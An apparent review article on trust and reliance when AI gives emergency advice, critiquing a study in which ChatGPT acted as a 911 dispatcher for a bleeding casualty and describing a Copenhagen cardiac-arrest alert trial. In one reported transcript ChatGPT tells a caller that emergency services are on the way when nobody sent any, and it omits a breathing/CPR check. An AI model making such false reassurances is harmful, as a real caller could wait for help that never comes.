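# Trust in AI advice during emergencies: first aid, cardiac arrest calls and trauma care

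## Trust, reliance and confidence when AI advises in an emergency

AI systems can now give instructions to members of the public, nurses and doctors during a medical emergency. In the simplest case, a bystander (a person at the scene with little or no training) follows instructions over the phone to help a man who is bleeding heavily from the thigh. These instructions usually come from a dispatcher, who answers the emergency number and talks the caller through what to do. They could also come from a large language model (LLM), an AI system trained on text that answers in ordinary language, such as the models behind ChatGPT. Researchers have already used ChatGPT as the dispatcher in a staged severe bleed.

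*Trust* is a person's attitude that the AI will help in a situation where being wrong has serious consequences, and researchers usually measure it by questionnaire. *Reliance* is what the person does with the advice, such as whether a bystander told to press on a wound does so. *Team performance* is how well the person and the AI do the task together, measured by external criteria such as how soon the bleeding stops.

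People can rely on advice they don't trust, and neither trust nor reliance guarantees good care. A bystander who doubts the AI's advice may follow it anyway because there is nobody else to ask. Another may trust the advice and follow every step, but press too lightly on the wound to stop the bleeding. *From testbeds to high-stakes work* (Kargarnovin, Hernandez and colleagues, 2026), a review of 104 studies of human-AI teams, likewise treats performance as a property of the joint system, not as the accuracy of the human or the AI alone. Only 11% of those studies dealt with emergency response and public safety, against 19% on games and entertainment, so much of what researchers know about such teams comes from calmer settings.

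### What sets an emergency apart

The AI has only the caller's description to work from, and a frightened caller may not have looked under the casualty's coat. The caller has little basis for judging the advice. Severe bleeding can kill within minutes, so there is no time to check a second source, and a wrong first step may leave no chance to try again.

Feedback is often missing too. People normally learn how much to trust a system by watching it succeed and fail, but the man may survive bad advice or die despite good advice, and once the ambulance has left, the bystander may never learn whether pressing on the wound helped. *Trust Calibration and Patient Decision in AI-Supported Infectious Disease Triage* (Yang and Malliaris, 2026) contrasts time-sensitive decisions about triage (sorting patients by urgency) with the low-stakes, feedback-rich settings of earlier research. A laboratory participant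 may see dozens of an AI's answers in an hour, while a bystander may use AI for first aid once in a lifetime.

Pressure also weakens the link between people's attitudes toward an AI and their use of it. Patton (2023), in the doctoral dissertation *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use*, cites Hoff and Bashir's theory that trust and reliance are less closely related when people cannot judge how much the automation is helping them and have little freedom to decide. Both conditions apply to a bystander in an emergency. Kargarnovin and colleagues cite evidence that people under time pressure may rely on an AI's suggestions even while judging the AI less useful. Mental load seems to have a similar effect. In *Measuring the effect of mental workload and explanations on appropriate AI reliance*, an experiment that recorded brain activity, participants relied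 on the AI appropriately when decisions were undemanding but tended to rely on it too much when decisions were demanding.

### Where the idea of appropriate trust comes from

Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, took up this problem long before LLMs existed. In 1997, Parasuraman and Riley named two failures in "Humans and Automation: Use, Misuse, Disuse, Abuse": misuse, which is relying on automation when that is not warranted, and disuse, which is rejecting automation that would have helped.

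*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) gives examples of people relying on automation too much and too little. When the cruise ship Royal Majesty's automated navigation system malfunctioned, the crew failed to intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Some paper mill operators rejected automated controllers and so lost part of the benefit.

The definition of trust as an attitude comes largely from Lee and See. In their account, beliefs about a system shape trust, trust shapes the intention to rely on the system, and that intention leads to action if circumstances allow. Trust therefore guides reliance but does not fully determine it. For example, an operator may trust the automation and intend to use it, but not have enough time to engage it.

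*Trust calibration* is the match between how much a person trusts the AI and how often it is right. Lee and See call it overtrust when trust exceeds what the system can do, and distrust when trust falls short. They also consider how well people adjust their trust to differences in performance, and whether they trust particular functions separately or only the system as a whole. Suppose an LLM gives excellent advice on bleeding and poor advice on poisoning. A person who trusts it moderately on both is about right on average, but trusts its advice on bleeding too little and its advice on poisoning too much.

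### Following wrong advice and rejecting right advice

*Overreliance* is following wrong AI advice, and *underreliance* is rejecting correct AI advice. How often people agree with the AI doesn't measure either, because a person who agrees with everything appears to have good judgment when the AI is mostly correct.

Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments that tried to do better. Ten of them simply checked whether the final decision followed right advice and departed from wrong advice. Another ten used a stricter method, which requires the person to answer alone before the AI's advice appears. That method counts only the cases in which either the person's first answer or the AI's advice was wrong, but not both:

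| Person's first answer | AI's advice | Person's final answer | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Right | The person rightly switched to the AI's answer |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Underreliance |
| Right | Wrong | Right | The person rightly kept their own answer |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Overreliance |

The simpler method counts a case as appropriate reliance when the person and the AI were both right from the start, but the stricter method does not, because the person might have ignored the advice.

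In 20 of the 22 experiments, participants gave their own answer before receiving the AI's advice. This design has become standard in this research, but it fits emergencies badly because a bystander does not commit to a plan before hearing advice over the phone. A faithful simulation of a call therefore has no first answer to compare with. Twenty of the 22 experiments also recruited novices, which suits questions about bystanders better than questions about nurses or doctors, and seven used a simulated AI instead of a working one.

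### Whether the AI's stated confidence is accurate

The bystander also hears how sure the AI sounds. A *confidence signal* is anything that indicates to the user how sure the AI is, such as a percentage, a hedging phrase or a tone of authority. *Model calibration* is how closely an AI's stated confidence matches how often it is right at that level of confidence. If an AI gives many answers with 90% confidence and nine in ten are correct, it is well calibrated at that level.

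The usual summary of model calibration is the *expected calibration error*. To compute it, a researcher sorts the AI's answers into groups by stated confidence, takes the gap in each group between average confidence and the share of right answers, and averages the gaps, giving larger groups more weight:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b} \frac{n_b}{N}\,\left|\,\text{accuracy}_b - \text{confidence}_b\,\right|$$

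Here $n_b$ is the number of answers in group $b$ and $N$ is the total number of answers. Suppose an AI gives 50 answers with 90% confidence, of which 35 are right, and another 50 with 60% confidence, of which 30 are right. The first group is 70% accurate, so the gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.20. The second is 60% accurate, so there is no gap. The expected calibration error is 0.5 × 0.20 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.10.

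All of that error comes from the answers given with 90% confidence, which a hurried person is presumably most likely to act on. Another AI with the same score of 0.10 could have its error in low-confidence answers, and would probably do less harm.

A coarser test compares average confidence with overall accuracy. In *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2024) classed an AI as overconfident when its stated confidence averaged 80% and its accuracy was 70%. This comparison is easy to follow, but opposite errors can cancel out. For example, an AI that states 90% confidence on half its cases and 50% on the rest, and is right 70% of the time in both halves, has average confidence equal to its accuracy even though its expected calibration error is 0.20.

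A well-calibrated AI can still be bad at the task. One that states 60% confidence on every case and is right on 60% of them has an expected calibration error of zero but is wrong four times in ten. Good calibration also doesn't guarantee that the person's trust will be calibrated, since the person has to notice the confidence signal and act on it. Spoken first-aid instructions such as "press harder" may convey confidence only through wording and tone, without the percentage needed to compute an expected calibration error.

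### When the person and the AI do worse than the AI alone

How often the pair gets the answer right depends on the AI's accuracy and on what the person does with good and bad advice:

$$\text{team accuracy} = a \cdot c + (1 - a) \cdot w$$

In this formula, $a$ is the AI's accuracy, $c$ is the chance the person ends up right when the AI is right, and $w$ is the chance the person ends up right when the AI is wrong. Underreliance lowers $c$, and overreliance lowers $w$.

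Suppose an AI is right in 80% of cases, and the person it advises ends up right in 95% of those. If the person also ends up right in 30% of the cases where the AI is wrong, the team's accuracy is 0.80 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.30 = 0.82. If that 30% drops to 10%, the team's accuracy is 0.78, which is lower than the AI's accuracy alone. To match the AI, the person must end up right in 20% of the cases where it is wrong.

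As an AI becomes more accurate, a person who rejects the same share of its right answers must correct a much larger share of its errors to compensate. If the AI is right 95% of the time and the person rejects one in twenty of its right answers, they must correct 95% of its errors just to match its accuracy. Patton notes that people often make the team less accurate than the automation alone because they fail to recognise accurate recommendations.

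Encouraging people to trust the AI more is not a reliable remedy, because greater trust can raise $c$ and lower $w$. *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* provides some evidence of this among dermatologists. Those with higher trust were better at switching to the AI's advice when it was right, but worse at keeping to their own judgement when it was wrong. In the example above, if greater trust raised $c$ from 0.95 to 0.98 and cut $w$ from 0.30 to 0.10, team accuracy would fall from 0.82 to about 0.80.

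The formula simplifies by treating every outcome as either right or wrong. It also treats $c$ and $w$ as fixed, although both probably depend on how hard the case is and how much time there is. Wrong advice may also be more common in hard cases, where the person is least able to spot it.

The choice of baseline also matters. The AI working alone is a realistic alternative for a diagnosis, but not for a bleeding leg, because a phone cannot press on a wound. If the bystander would have done the right thing half the time without help, 0.78 is a large improvement, even though the AI's advice was right at a higher rate. Compared with a trained human dispatcher, it might be no improvement.

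### What the questionnaires can and cannot show

*Teamwork appraisal* means participants' own ratings of the AI teammate, the workload and their own ability. Experimenters like these ratings because they are easy to collect, and they often use the same few instruments.

People use the NASA Task Load Index to rate how mentally and physically demanding a task was, how rushed and frustrated they felt, how hard they worked and how well they think they did. If an experiment tests the task both with and without an AI, the index can show whether the task felt easier with one. Because people rate their own performance, the index cannot show whether they did the task well. Patton adds that workload ratings may stop reflecting the actual demands once a person's mental resources are at capacity. A first-time rescuer may well be at that point.

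*Self-efficacy* is a person's belief that they can handle a difficult situation. The Generalized Self-Efficacy scale measures it with ten statements about coping with problems, which people rate from "not at all true" to "exactly true". Researchers can use it before and after an exercise to see whether people feel more capable. But the statements are about life in general, not bleeding or AI, and people can feel capable without being skilled.

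In Patton's experiments, people used automation more when their trust in it was high relative to their confidence in themselves. A novice and a surgeon with the same trust score might therefore behave quite differently.

Team trust scales measure participants' attitudes by having them rate how dependable, competent or well-intentioned a teammate seemed. Participants usually give these ratings after the task, when they may already have an idea of how it went. Researchers cannot tell whether a rating of six out of seven is too high unless they also know how often the AI was right. Studies are also hard to compare. Patton cites a literature review that found more than 30 different measures of trust.

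### How closely trust ratings follow behaviour

Trust ratings predict reliance poorly, so a questionnaire usually cannot replace observing what people do. Patton gathered published correlations between people's trust in automation and their dependence on it, which included both using a system and acting on its recommendations. The weighted average was 0.15, so differences in trust accounted for only about 2% of the variation in dependence. Individual results ranged from −0.23 to 0.71, and the highest came from a study of six people. These correlations compare people with one another, so they do not show whether one person relies on a system more as their own trust in it grows.

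*The relationship of trust and dependence* (Patton and Wickens, 2024), a review of the same question, also covered experiments that varied the automation's reliability. As reliability increased, trust ratings rose twice as fast as dependence. Among the dermatologists, who were judging advice from a clinical AI, trust explained 5.8% of the variance in reliance.

Trust and reliance also seem to be only loosely linked when trust falls. In *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk*, Fike, Wang and Bashir (2026) conclude that a drop in reported trust does not consistently bring a matching drop in reliance. In one study they reviewed, a higher-risk framing affected people's stated trust more than their actual reliance. This bears directly on emergencies, but the review covers only six studies, and the experimenters introduced AI errors in only one of them.

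An early description of the project (Schreck, Klingbell and Grüzner, 2023, in *Overtrust in Algorithms*) sets out an investment game played for money in which a player receives advice in a single round. If the final experiment kept to that plan, players never saw the advice go wrong repeatedly, so the result provides little evidence about how trust and reliance change when it does.

In *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation*, people's dependence changed with the automation's reliability but their trust ratings did not, the reverse of what the reviews would predict. *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* cites earlier research that found a strong relationship between ratings and behaviour, and several studies that did not. There is fairly good evidence that ratings and behaviour can diverge, but not about which changes first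 or by more.

One reason trust and reliance can differ is that people rely on what is available. Students in *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) had little confidence in AI's competence, particularly in mathematics, but still used it heavily. "If I am stuck at 2 AM, AI is my only option," one explained. A bystander alone with a casualty has even fewer options, so a low trust score would be a poor predictor of whether they would follow AI advice.

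## First aid for severe bleeding with ChatGPT as the emergency dispatcher

In *Human-AI Communication in First Aid Response*, Grace, Son and colleagues (2025) asked 25 people with no first aid training to treat a bleeding mannequin while ChatGPT acted as the 911 dispatcher. Only five controlled the bleeding. The other 20 trusted ChatGPT about as much as those five did, and felt about as capable.

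Emergency call centres in the United States have heavy call volumes and trouble hiring staff, and the industry is exploring AI for non-emergency calls and automatic alarms. Grace and colleagues went further and had ChatGPT handle the whole emergency conversation. They wanted to see how an untrained person and a general-purpose LLM work together, partly because people may turn to the assistant on their phone in an emergency. They did not expect ChatGPT to match a professional call taker, who follows a precise script to gather information and send help.

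The sessions ran from February to April 2024 and used what the researchers call ChatGPT-3, presumably GPT-3.5, which powered the free version of ChatGPT at the time. Its advice is poor evidence of what a current model would tell a caller. UC San Diego's *AI-Powered CPR Coach Outperforms 911 Dispatchers in Guiding Bystander Resuscitation* describes a newer system that gave every required step in simulated calls. The way untrained people respond to spoken instructions has probably changed less.

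### How each session worked

The participants were 12 women and 13 men, all students or staff at a large US public university. All but two were between 18 and 27. The researchers told them to work with ChatGPT, and no other help, on an emergency that needed first aid, and to say "I'm done" when they thought they had finished. The participants did not know what the emergency would be.

Participants found a mannequin lying face down in a cubicle with a deep shoulder wound. A research assistant outside pumped fake blood through it by hand, in pulses like those from a cut artery. A phone rang, and ChatGPT answered by asking what the emergency was. A plug-in turned the chat into a spoken conversation, like a call on speakerphone, and ChatGPT could not see the wound.

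The researchers had refined ChatGPT's role prompt over several rounds of pilot tests. They instructed ChatGPT to act as a 911 call taker, assess the emergency and give "authoritative, lifesaving instruction" until first responders arrived. ChatGPT had to keep each reply under 30 words, always ask a follow-up question, ask only one question at a time, and be courteous and professional. The prompt contained no first aid protocol, so the medical content came from the model's training. The researchers did not ask ChatGPT to mention doubts, and callers saw no confidence score, so ChatGPT's authoritative manner was their only indication of its confidence.

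Trained evaluators scored the first aid from 1 to 5, based on whether the caller found the right wound, covered it with cloth or gauze, pressed on it firmly and directly, and kept pressing until the session ended. Grace and colleagues checked that the people coding the transcripts agreed with one another, but report no such check for the evaluators.

After the session, participants filled in a five-item team trust scale, the Generalized Self-Efficacy scale and the NASA Task Load Index, and then gave an interview. One of the paper's research questions is how working with an AI affects people's workload and belief in their own ability. The experiment cannot measure these effects, because participants did not complete the scales beforehand and nobody did the task without ChatGPT.

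### First aid scores and participants' ratings

The average first aid score was 2.0. One person scored 5, two scored 4, two scored 3, eleven scored 2, and nine got the lowest possible score. Grace and colleagues counted a score of 3 or more as high performance because those five participants used gauze and applied and maintained firm pressure. The others each failed to do at least one of these things.

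The table compares the two groups. The correlations come from the individual scores in the paper's appendix. A correlation can range from −1 to 1, and 0 means no linear relationship.

| Measure and scale | 5 high scorers | 20 low scorers | Correlation with first aid score (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First aid score (1 to 5) | 3.8 | 1.6 | |
| Trust in ChatGPT (5 to 25) | 18.0 | 18.6 | −0.17 (−0.53 to 0.24) |
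| Self-efficacy (10 to 40) | 32.0 | 32.3 | −0.01 (−0.40 to 0.39) |
| Workload (0 to 100) | 56.7 | 58.5 | −0.10 (−0.48 to 0.31) |

Some participants' trust in ChatGPT did not match their scores. The only person to score 5 gave it 14 out of 25 for trust, one of the lowest ratings in the experiment, while a woman who scored 1 gave it the full 25. Another participant who scored 1 said he had trusted ChatGPT right away and was impressed by its performance. Two people who scored 2 told the interviewer that the advice had worked.

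Participants' trust in ChatGPT averaged 18.5, or 3.7 out of 5 per question, which is between neutral and "agree". Four of the 25 gave ratings below neutral. Grace and colleagues' statement that participants "consistently reported high self-efficacy and trust" therefore slightly overstates their trust. Participants who trusted ChatGPT more did not feel more capable, as the correlation between trust and self-efficacy was −0.03.

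Women averaged 2.6 on the first aid score and men 1.5, and eight of the nine people with the lowest score were men. Grace and colleagues mention that the high scorers were mostly female and younger but do not examine this further. The pattern may well be chance, since it comes from looking through the data of only 25 people. Still, it suggests that something about the participants themselves, such as informal knowledge of first aid, affected the result. The researchers acknowledge that they recruited people without formal training but did not account for what those people already knew.

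### Most low scorers had heard the right instructions

ChatGPT's instructions varied from call to call, although the wound was always the same. Grace and colleagues counted how many participants received each kind at least once:

| Instruction | All 25 | 5 high scorers | 20 low scorers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apply pressure | 24 (96%) | 5 | 19 |
| Use a cloth or gauze | 23 (92%) | 4 | 19 |
| Maintain pressure | 18 (72%) | 4 | 14 |
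| Reposition the body | 13 (52%) | 3 | 10 |
| Assess the bleeding | 12 (48%) | 2 | 10 |
| Use a tourniquet, or look for materials | 5 (20%) | 1 | 4 |
| Pack the wound | 1 (4%) | 0 | 1 |

Seven people were never told to keep pressing on the wound, which is a serious omission. *Stop the bleed*, a clinical practice guideline on controlling bleeding before the patient reaches hospital, recommends manual pressure with gauze as the first choice and warns that letting go can restart the bleeding.

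But missing instructions do not explain most of the failures. Among the 20 low scorers, one never heard "apply pressure", one never heard "use a cloth" and six never heard "maintain pressure", so at least 12 heard all three instructions and still failed. Among the five high scorers, one used gauze and one maintained pressure without hearing the instruction to do so.

Those 12 or more people may have pressed too lightly, let go too soon or pressed in the wrong place. The appendix gives only each person's total score, so it is impossible to tell which. Pressing too lightly is plausible because, according to *Provider Fatigue During Direct Manual Compression for Life-Threatening Bleeding*, a deep wound takes a lot of force to compress. A novice can't tell from the instruction "Apply firm pressure" how hard to press.

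Good trust ratings combined with poor first aid do not prove that callers trusted ChatGPT too much, although Grace and colleagues warn of "blind trust". Callers were right to follow the basic instructions, and a more sceptical caller would not have pressed any harder on the wound. The first aid scores also depend on how well callers carried out the advice. Grace and colleagues describe some instructions as inaccurate but do not count them, so nobody can check whether an average trust rating of 18.5 was too high.

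ChatGPT gave some advice that was wrong for this wound. Grace and colleagues treat tourniquets, repositioning and wound packing as supplementary steps that are often inappropriate and can cause harm, but packing, unlike the other two, can be appropriate for a deep shoulder wound. Resuscitation Council UK's *First aid guidelines* (2025) reserve tourniquets for limbs and place them 5 to 7 cm above the injury, which leaves nowhere to put one for a shoulder wound. Under the same guidelines, some wounds need a dressing packed into them before the rescuer presses. The American Heart Association's first aid guidelines (2024) also recommend direct pressure followed by a tourniquet or packing, depending on where the wound is. ChatGPT mentioned a tourniquet to five callers and packing to only one, so it offered the less suitable option more often.

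### One call from start to finish

Grace and colleagues print one transcript in full as a typical example. The caller, P15, was a 20-year-old woman whose first aid score was 2.

She first reported that someone had been shot and was bleeding. ChatGPT asked whether the person was conscious and breathing, and she answered no. It did not ask whether she was safe, although the danger after a shooting is obvious and both the Resuscitation Council UK and the American Heart Association put a check for danger first.

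That answer is ambiguous, because the casualty might have been unconscious but breathing, or not breathing. The role prompt required ChatGPT to ask one question at a time, but it had combined two. Without asking her to clarify, ChatGPT told her to stay calm and press on the wound with a clean cloth, then asked exactly where the wound was.

A person who is unresponsive and not breathing normally may be in cardiac arrest and need cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR), which keeps blood moving through repeated chest compressions. Resuscitation Council UK's *Adult basic life support guidelines* (2025) advise calling for help for anyone who is unresponsive, then checking their breathing. They also advise rescuers not to worry about seriously injuring someone who turns out not to be in cardiac arrest, because the risk of harm from CPR is low. The guidelines recommend training call handlers to recognise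 cardiac arrest and give CPR instructions by phone. ChatGPT should therefore have asked immediately whether the casualty was breathing normally, and prepared to give CPR instructions if not. The guidelines were published after the session, but CPR for people who are unresponsive and not breathing normally was already standard advice in 2024.

Telling her to press on the wound was reasonable in itself, because controlling the bleeding is part of the resuscitation when blood loss has stopped the heart. The review *Contemporary management of traumatic cardiac arrest and peri-arrest states* recommends treating the causes at the same time if possible, and direct pressure is still the main treatment for external bleeding. A rescuer alone cannot easily press on a shoulder and compress a chest at once, so a dispatcher would have to help her decide which to do first. ChatGPT never raised this question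 because it never returned to the subject of breathing.

She said the wound was in the right shoulder and the bleeding was not slowing. ChatGPT told her to keep applying firm pressure and asked if she could raise the shoulder above the heart. She said she couldn't. The Resuscitation Council UK guidelines do not include elevation for life-threatening bleeding, although at least one regional guideline does. *Increasing prehospital tourniquet use attributed to non-indicated use* describes an Australian protocol that goes from direct pressure to elevation and then to a tourniquet. The advice therefore had some basis, but it was hard to carry out on a casualty lying face down with a shoulder wound. Packing the wound would have been a better next step, but ChatGPT did not suggest it.

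ChatGPT then asked about signs of shock, such as pale or clammy skin, and she reported some. It told her to keep the person warm, reassure them and keep monitoring their breathing, although she had indicated earlier that the casualty was not both conscious and breathing. It added that emergency services were on the way, although nobody had asked her for an address. In its last reply, it told her to stay on the line and then said goodbye. Telling a caller that help is coming does no harm in a simulation, and Grace and colleagues had not set ChatGPT up to send any, but a real caller who believed it could wait for an ambulance that nobody had sent.

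P15 was one of the low scorers who received all three basic instructions ("apply pressure", "use a clean cloth" and "keep applying pressure"). Her trust rating of 18 was close to the average, but her self-efficacy score of 26 was the lowest of all 25 participants and her workload score of 76.3 was among the highest. She told the interviewer that ChatGPT gave good advice but she would have liked "more guidance rather than just telling me what to do".

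### ChatGPT led and the callers followed

Grace and colleagues describe ChatGPT as the leader and instructor and the caller as the follower, a division of roles that appeared in all 25 sessions. ChatGPT gave commands in 74% of its turns and asked questions in 62%. Callers never gave ChatGPT a command. They asked questions in 11% of their turns and made statements in 91%, usually to answer a question or report progress.

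The experiment's design made this very likely. The role prompt required ChatGPT to give instructions and end every reply with a question, and the participants were novices who thought of the exchange as a 911 call. People calling a human dispatcher may behave similarly, but the experiment had no such group for comparison, so it cannot show whether talking to an AI made callers unusually passive.

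A caller's passivity matters when the dispatcher makes a mistake. P15 mentioned the most important fact in the call, the casualty's condition, but did not repeat it when ChatGPT moved on. If she meant that the person was not breathing, a caller with some training might have interrupted to say so again.

### What 25 people can and cannot rule out

Grace and colleagues conclude that they found no association between trust and performance. That is accurate, but it is easy to mistake for evidence that there is none. The calculation shows how much uncertainty remains. For each participant, take how far their first aid score was from the average and multiply it by how far their trust rating was from the average. These products add up to −15. The squared distances add up to 28 for the first aid scores and 286.24 for the trust ratings, so the correlation is:

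$$r = \frac{-15}{\sqrt{28 \times 286.24}} \approx -0.17$$

To get an interval, a standard method converts $r$ to a different scale, adds and subtracts a margin that depends on the number of people, $n$, and converts the results back:

$$\operatorname{artanh}(r) \pm \frac{1.96}{\sqrt{n-3}} = -0.169 \pm 0.418$$

On the original scale, the interval is −0.53 to 0.24. The results are compatible with a weak positive relationship between performance and trust in ChatGPT, or a fairly strong negative one, in which people who did worse tended to trust it more. A strong positive relationship would be hard to reconcile with these data. The interval includes the average correlation of 0.15 that Patton found between trust in automation and dependence on it, although dependence is not the same as performance.

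With 25 people, a correlation must be stronger than about 0.40 in either direction to reach the usual threshold for statistical significance. Researchers would need roughly 190 participants for an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.2. The comparison between high and low scorers is also imprecise, because one group has only five people. High scorers' average trust was 0.6 points lower, with a 95% interval from 4.2 points lower to 3.0 points higher.

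The task was also so hard for these participants that 20 of the 25 scored 1 or 2. When scores vary so little, a correlation with anything else is difficult to detect. The few high scorers could also have distorted the result, but replacing the scores and ratings with their ranks still gives −0.17. The result for self-efficacy has the same limits. Its correlation of −0.01 isn't firm evidence of no relationship, because the interval extends to about 0.4 in both directions.

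### The correlations that did reach significance

Grace and colleagues also looked for links between what was said in each call and four outcomes: trust, self-efficacy, workload and the first aid score. They list 21 measures of communication, from the number of turns to the number of commands about tourniquets. One of them, the share of human turns with a command, was always zero. Pairing the other 20 with the four outcomes gives 80 possible correlations. If none of these relationships were real, about four would be expected to reach significance by chance. The researchers report three significant correlations and mention no correction for the number of tests.

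The first aid score was higher when ChatGPT gave commands in a larger share of its turns (r = 0.516) and when it made statements in a larger share (r = 0.426). Grace and colleagues suggest that repeated instructions and feedback may have helped people do the task. Causation could also run the other way, since ChatGPT can comment on progress when a caller reports that the bleeding is slowing.

There is a further problem with these figures. The researchers also report how ChatGPT's style of speaking related to other features of the conversation, and two of those results are identical to the two above:

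| Relationship | r | p |
|---|---|---|
| First aid score and ChatGPT's commands | 0.516 | 0.010 |
| ChatGPT's statements and ChatGPT's commands | 0.516 | 0.010 |
| First aid score and ChatGPT's statements | 0.426 | 0.038 |
| Callers' questions and ChatGPT's commands | 0.426 | 0.038 |

One such match could be a coincidence, but two make a copying error more likely. The appendix leaves out the communication measures, so readers cannot check which figures are right. The p-values also fit 24 sessions better than 25, so one session may be missing from this part of the analysis. Until someone checks the original data, the link between ChatGPT's commands and better first aid is too doubtful to guide the design of an AI dispatcher.

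People whose conversations had more turns tended to trust ChatGPT less (r = −0.517), but trust was not significantly related to how long the task took. Perhaps ChatGPT misheard or repeated itself in the calls with many turns, and one participant called it "glitchy". The correlation could be due to chance, but it seems to conflict with the researchers' broader conclusion that differences in communication did not affect trust.

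### Whether good performance as a dispatcher produces trust

Grace and colleagues argue from these results that trust comes mainly from how well the AI performs its role. When an AI dispatcher guides people effectively through a hard task, they trust it, and how it communicates matters less. The paper connects this to earlier work by Zhang and colleagues, who found that an AI teammate's proactive communication can build trust when it helps people perform.

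The experiment does not test this idea because ChatGPT led all 25 sessions. There was no group in which it followed, shared the lead or was made to lead badly. Since its leading role was the same in every session, that role cannot explain why one person rated their trust at 13 and another at 25.

The relevant data offer little support for the claim that effective guidance produced trust, because callers who controlled the bleeding did not trust ChatGPT more than callers who failed to. Callers did not know their scores, so their trust may instead have depended on how effective the guidance seemed. This explanation fits the interviews better. Participants praised clear, step-by-step instructions, and several thought the advice had worked when the evaluators judged that the first aid had not. If this explanation is right, trust would be a poor sign of whether the guidance was effective.

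The interviews suggest other sources of trust. One man trusted ChatGPT because it confirmed what he already suspected was right. The woman who gave the maximum rating said that hearing it talk felt like having someone there to help, and that having nothing would be worse. Another woman, who said she was very nervous, found it calm and reassuring. The woman who scored 5 found it hard to trust an AI at first, but began to once it gave accurate information. Her account is the closest to the researchers' explanation, yet her rating of 14 was among the lowest.

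The setting may also have contributed, since a ringing phone, a 911 greeting and an authoritative tone all suggest a competent official service, and participants knew they had no other help. Grace and colleagues propose that people tend to defer to an AI that takes an authoritative role in this kind of call. To test that, they would have needed some callers to hear the same instructions in a more tentative voice.

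A comparison with human dispatchers would be just as useful. It would help show whether callers averaged 2.0 because of ChatGPT or because it is hard to guide a novice's hands by voice alone. A group with no dispatcher would show whether ChatGPT helped callers or hindered them. In *Effect and accuracy of emergency dispatch telephone guidance to bystanders in trauma*, Bakke, Steinvik and colleagues (2017) had ambulance crews fill in a standard form on bystanders' first aid in real emergencies for 18 months, partly to find out whether guidance from human dispatchers improved it.

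### Proposed remedies and later experiments

Grace and colleagues propose several design changes to such systems but tested none of them. One is to give callers feedback as they work, such as the time elapsed, how quickly they took the first action and any critical steps they have missed. This proposal fits the evidence best, since at least 12 callers failed after hearing the right basic instructions. It would be hard to build for a phone call because a system that receives only audio cannot measure how hard the caller is pressing. The system must also change its advice when the caller reports that it isn't working. When P15 told ChatGPT that the bleeding was not slowing, it gave more of the same instruction and asked P15 to raise the shoulder.

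Verification prompts would be easier to add. The researchers' example is a reminder to double-check where the gauze is. A prompt this specific might help callers notice that the gauze has slipped off the wound, but it would work less well for callers who wrongly believe they are doing everything right, as several participants apparently did.

They also suggest confidence scores and disclaimers, such as a warning that a recommendation is based on partial information. In this experiment, that warning would have been true of every instruction, because ChatGPT never saw the wound. Repeating it each time would not help a caller tell good advice from bad, and might make them hesitate to press on the wound. A warning given only when ChatGPT got an unclear answer about breathing would be more useful, though asking again would be better still.

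The remaining proposal is to make the roles negotiable, so that callers could question or override the AI. When time allowed, the AI might also ask whether the caller wanted it to take the lead. P15's call shows why the freedom to object could matter. That freedom would help most when callers know enough to recognise a mistake, but these participants had no first aid training. Discussing who should lead would also delay care for someone who is bleeding heavily.

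The same group has since compared AI with human helpers, which this experiment did not do. Son's *Curriculum Vitae* (2026) lists a paper, co-written by Grace, that compares teams of two humans with human-AI teams in two simulated medical emergencies. It was under review at *Human Factors* in August 2026. A second paper, by Son and two other colleagues, on how people speak to human and AI responders was also under review. The researchers presented the work at several conferences in 2025, including in a talk titled "Call 9-1-1 or Call ChatGPT?", and Son's 2026 talks include one on how to prompt an LLM to be a better teammate.

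## Cardiac arrest calls: AI alerts for dispatchers and AI instructions for bystanders

When someone's heart stops, a dispatcher has to recognise the cardiac arrest from what the caller says and then get the caller to start chest compressions. Researchers have tried AI for both tasks. In Copenhagen, a model monitored emergency calls and alerted the dispatcher when it detected a likely arrest. More recently, an American team built an LLM that gives the CPR instructions itself, much as ChatGPT did for first aid in the bleeding experiment.

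In the Copenhagen trial, the patient was typically about 70 and had collapsed at home, and the caller was most often a relative. The police answered the emergency number, 112, and took about 15 seconds to hand over to a medical dispatcher. Without help from AI, dispatchers took an average of 1 minute 42 seconds from the start of the call to recognise the arrest. When they gave CPR instructions, they began after about two and a half minutes. *Telephone-assisted cardiopulmonary resuscitation in a simulated environment* (Caplliure-Llopis, Bonet and colleagues, 2025) cites research that found every minute without CPR lowers the chance of survival by 7–10%.

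### Alerts for dispatchers in Copenhagen

*Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues, 2021) tested the alerts on live calls from September 2018 to December 2019, so the technology is much older than today's LLMs. One neural network turned the call into text, and a classifier used the text to update the estimated probability of a cardiac arrest every second. If the probability passed a set threshold, a conspicuous alert could appear on the dispatcher's main screen.

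The dispatchers were nurses and paramedics with six weeks of training in handling emergency calls. They could ignore an alert or act on it by immediately sending an ambulance and a vehicle staffed by a physician.

The researchers randomised calls, not dispatchers. Each time the model suspected an arrest, a random number decided whether the alert appeared or stayed hidden. The researchers later checked the national cardiac arrest registry to see which patients had really been in arrest. They also excluded some calls, such as those in which CPR had begun before the call. That left 654 confirmed arrests:

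| Outcome | Alert shown (318 calls) | Alert hidden (336 calls) |
|---|---|---|
| Dispatcher recognised the arrest | 296 (93.1%) | 304 (90.5%) |
| Average time to recognition | 1.7 minutes | 1.7 minutes |
| Dispatcher began CPR instructions | 206 (64.8%) | 208 (61.9%) |
| Average time to CPR instructions | 2.5 minutes | 2.5 minutes |

None of the differences was statistically significant. The 95% interval for the difference in recognition runs from about 2 percentage points worse with alerts to 7 points better. Alerts could still have a useful benefit, because a 7-point improvement would eliminate most of the 9.5% of these arrests that dispatchers missed when they saw no alert.

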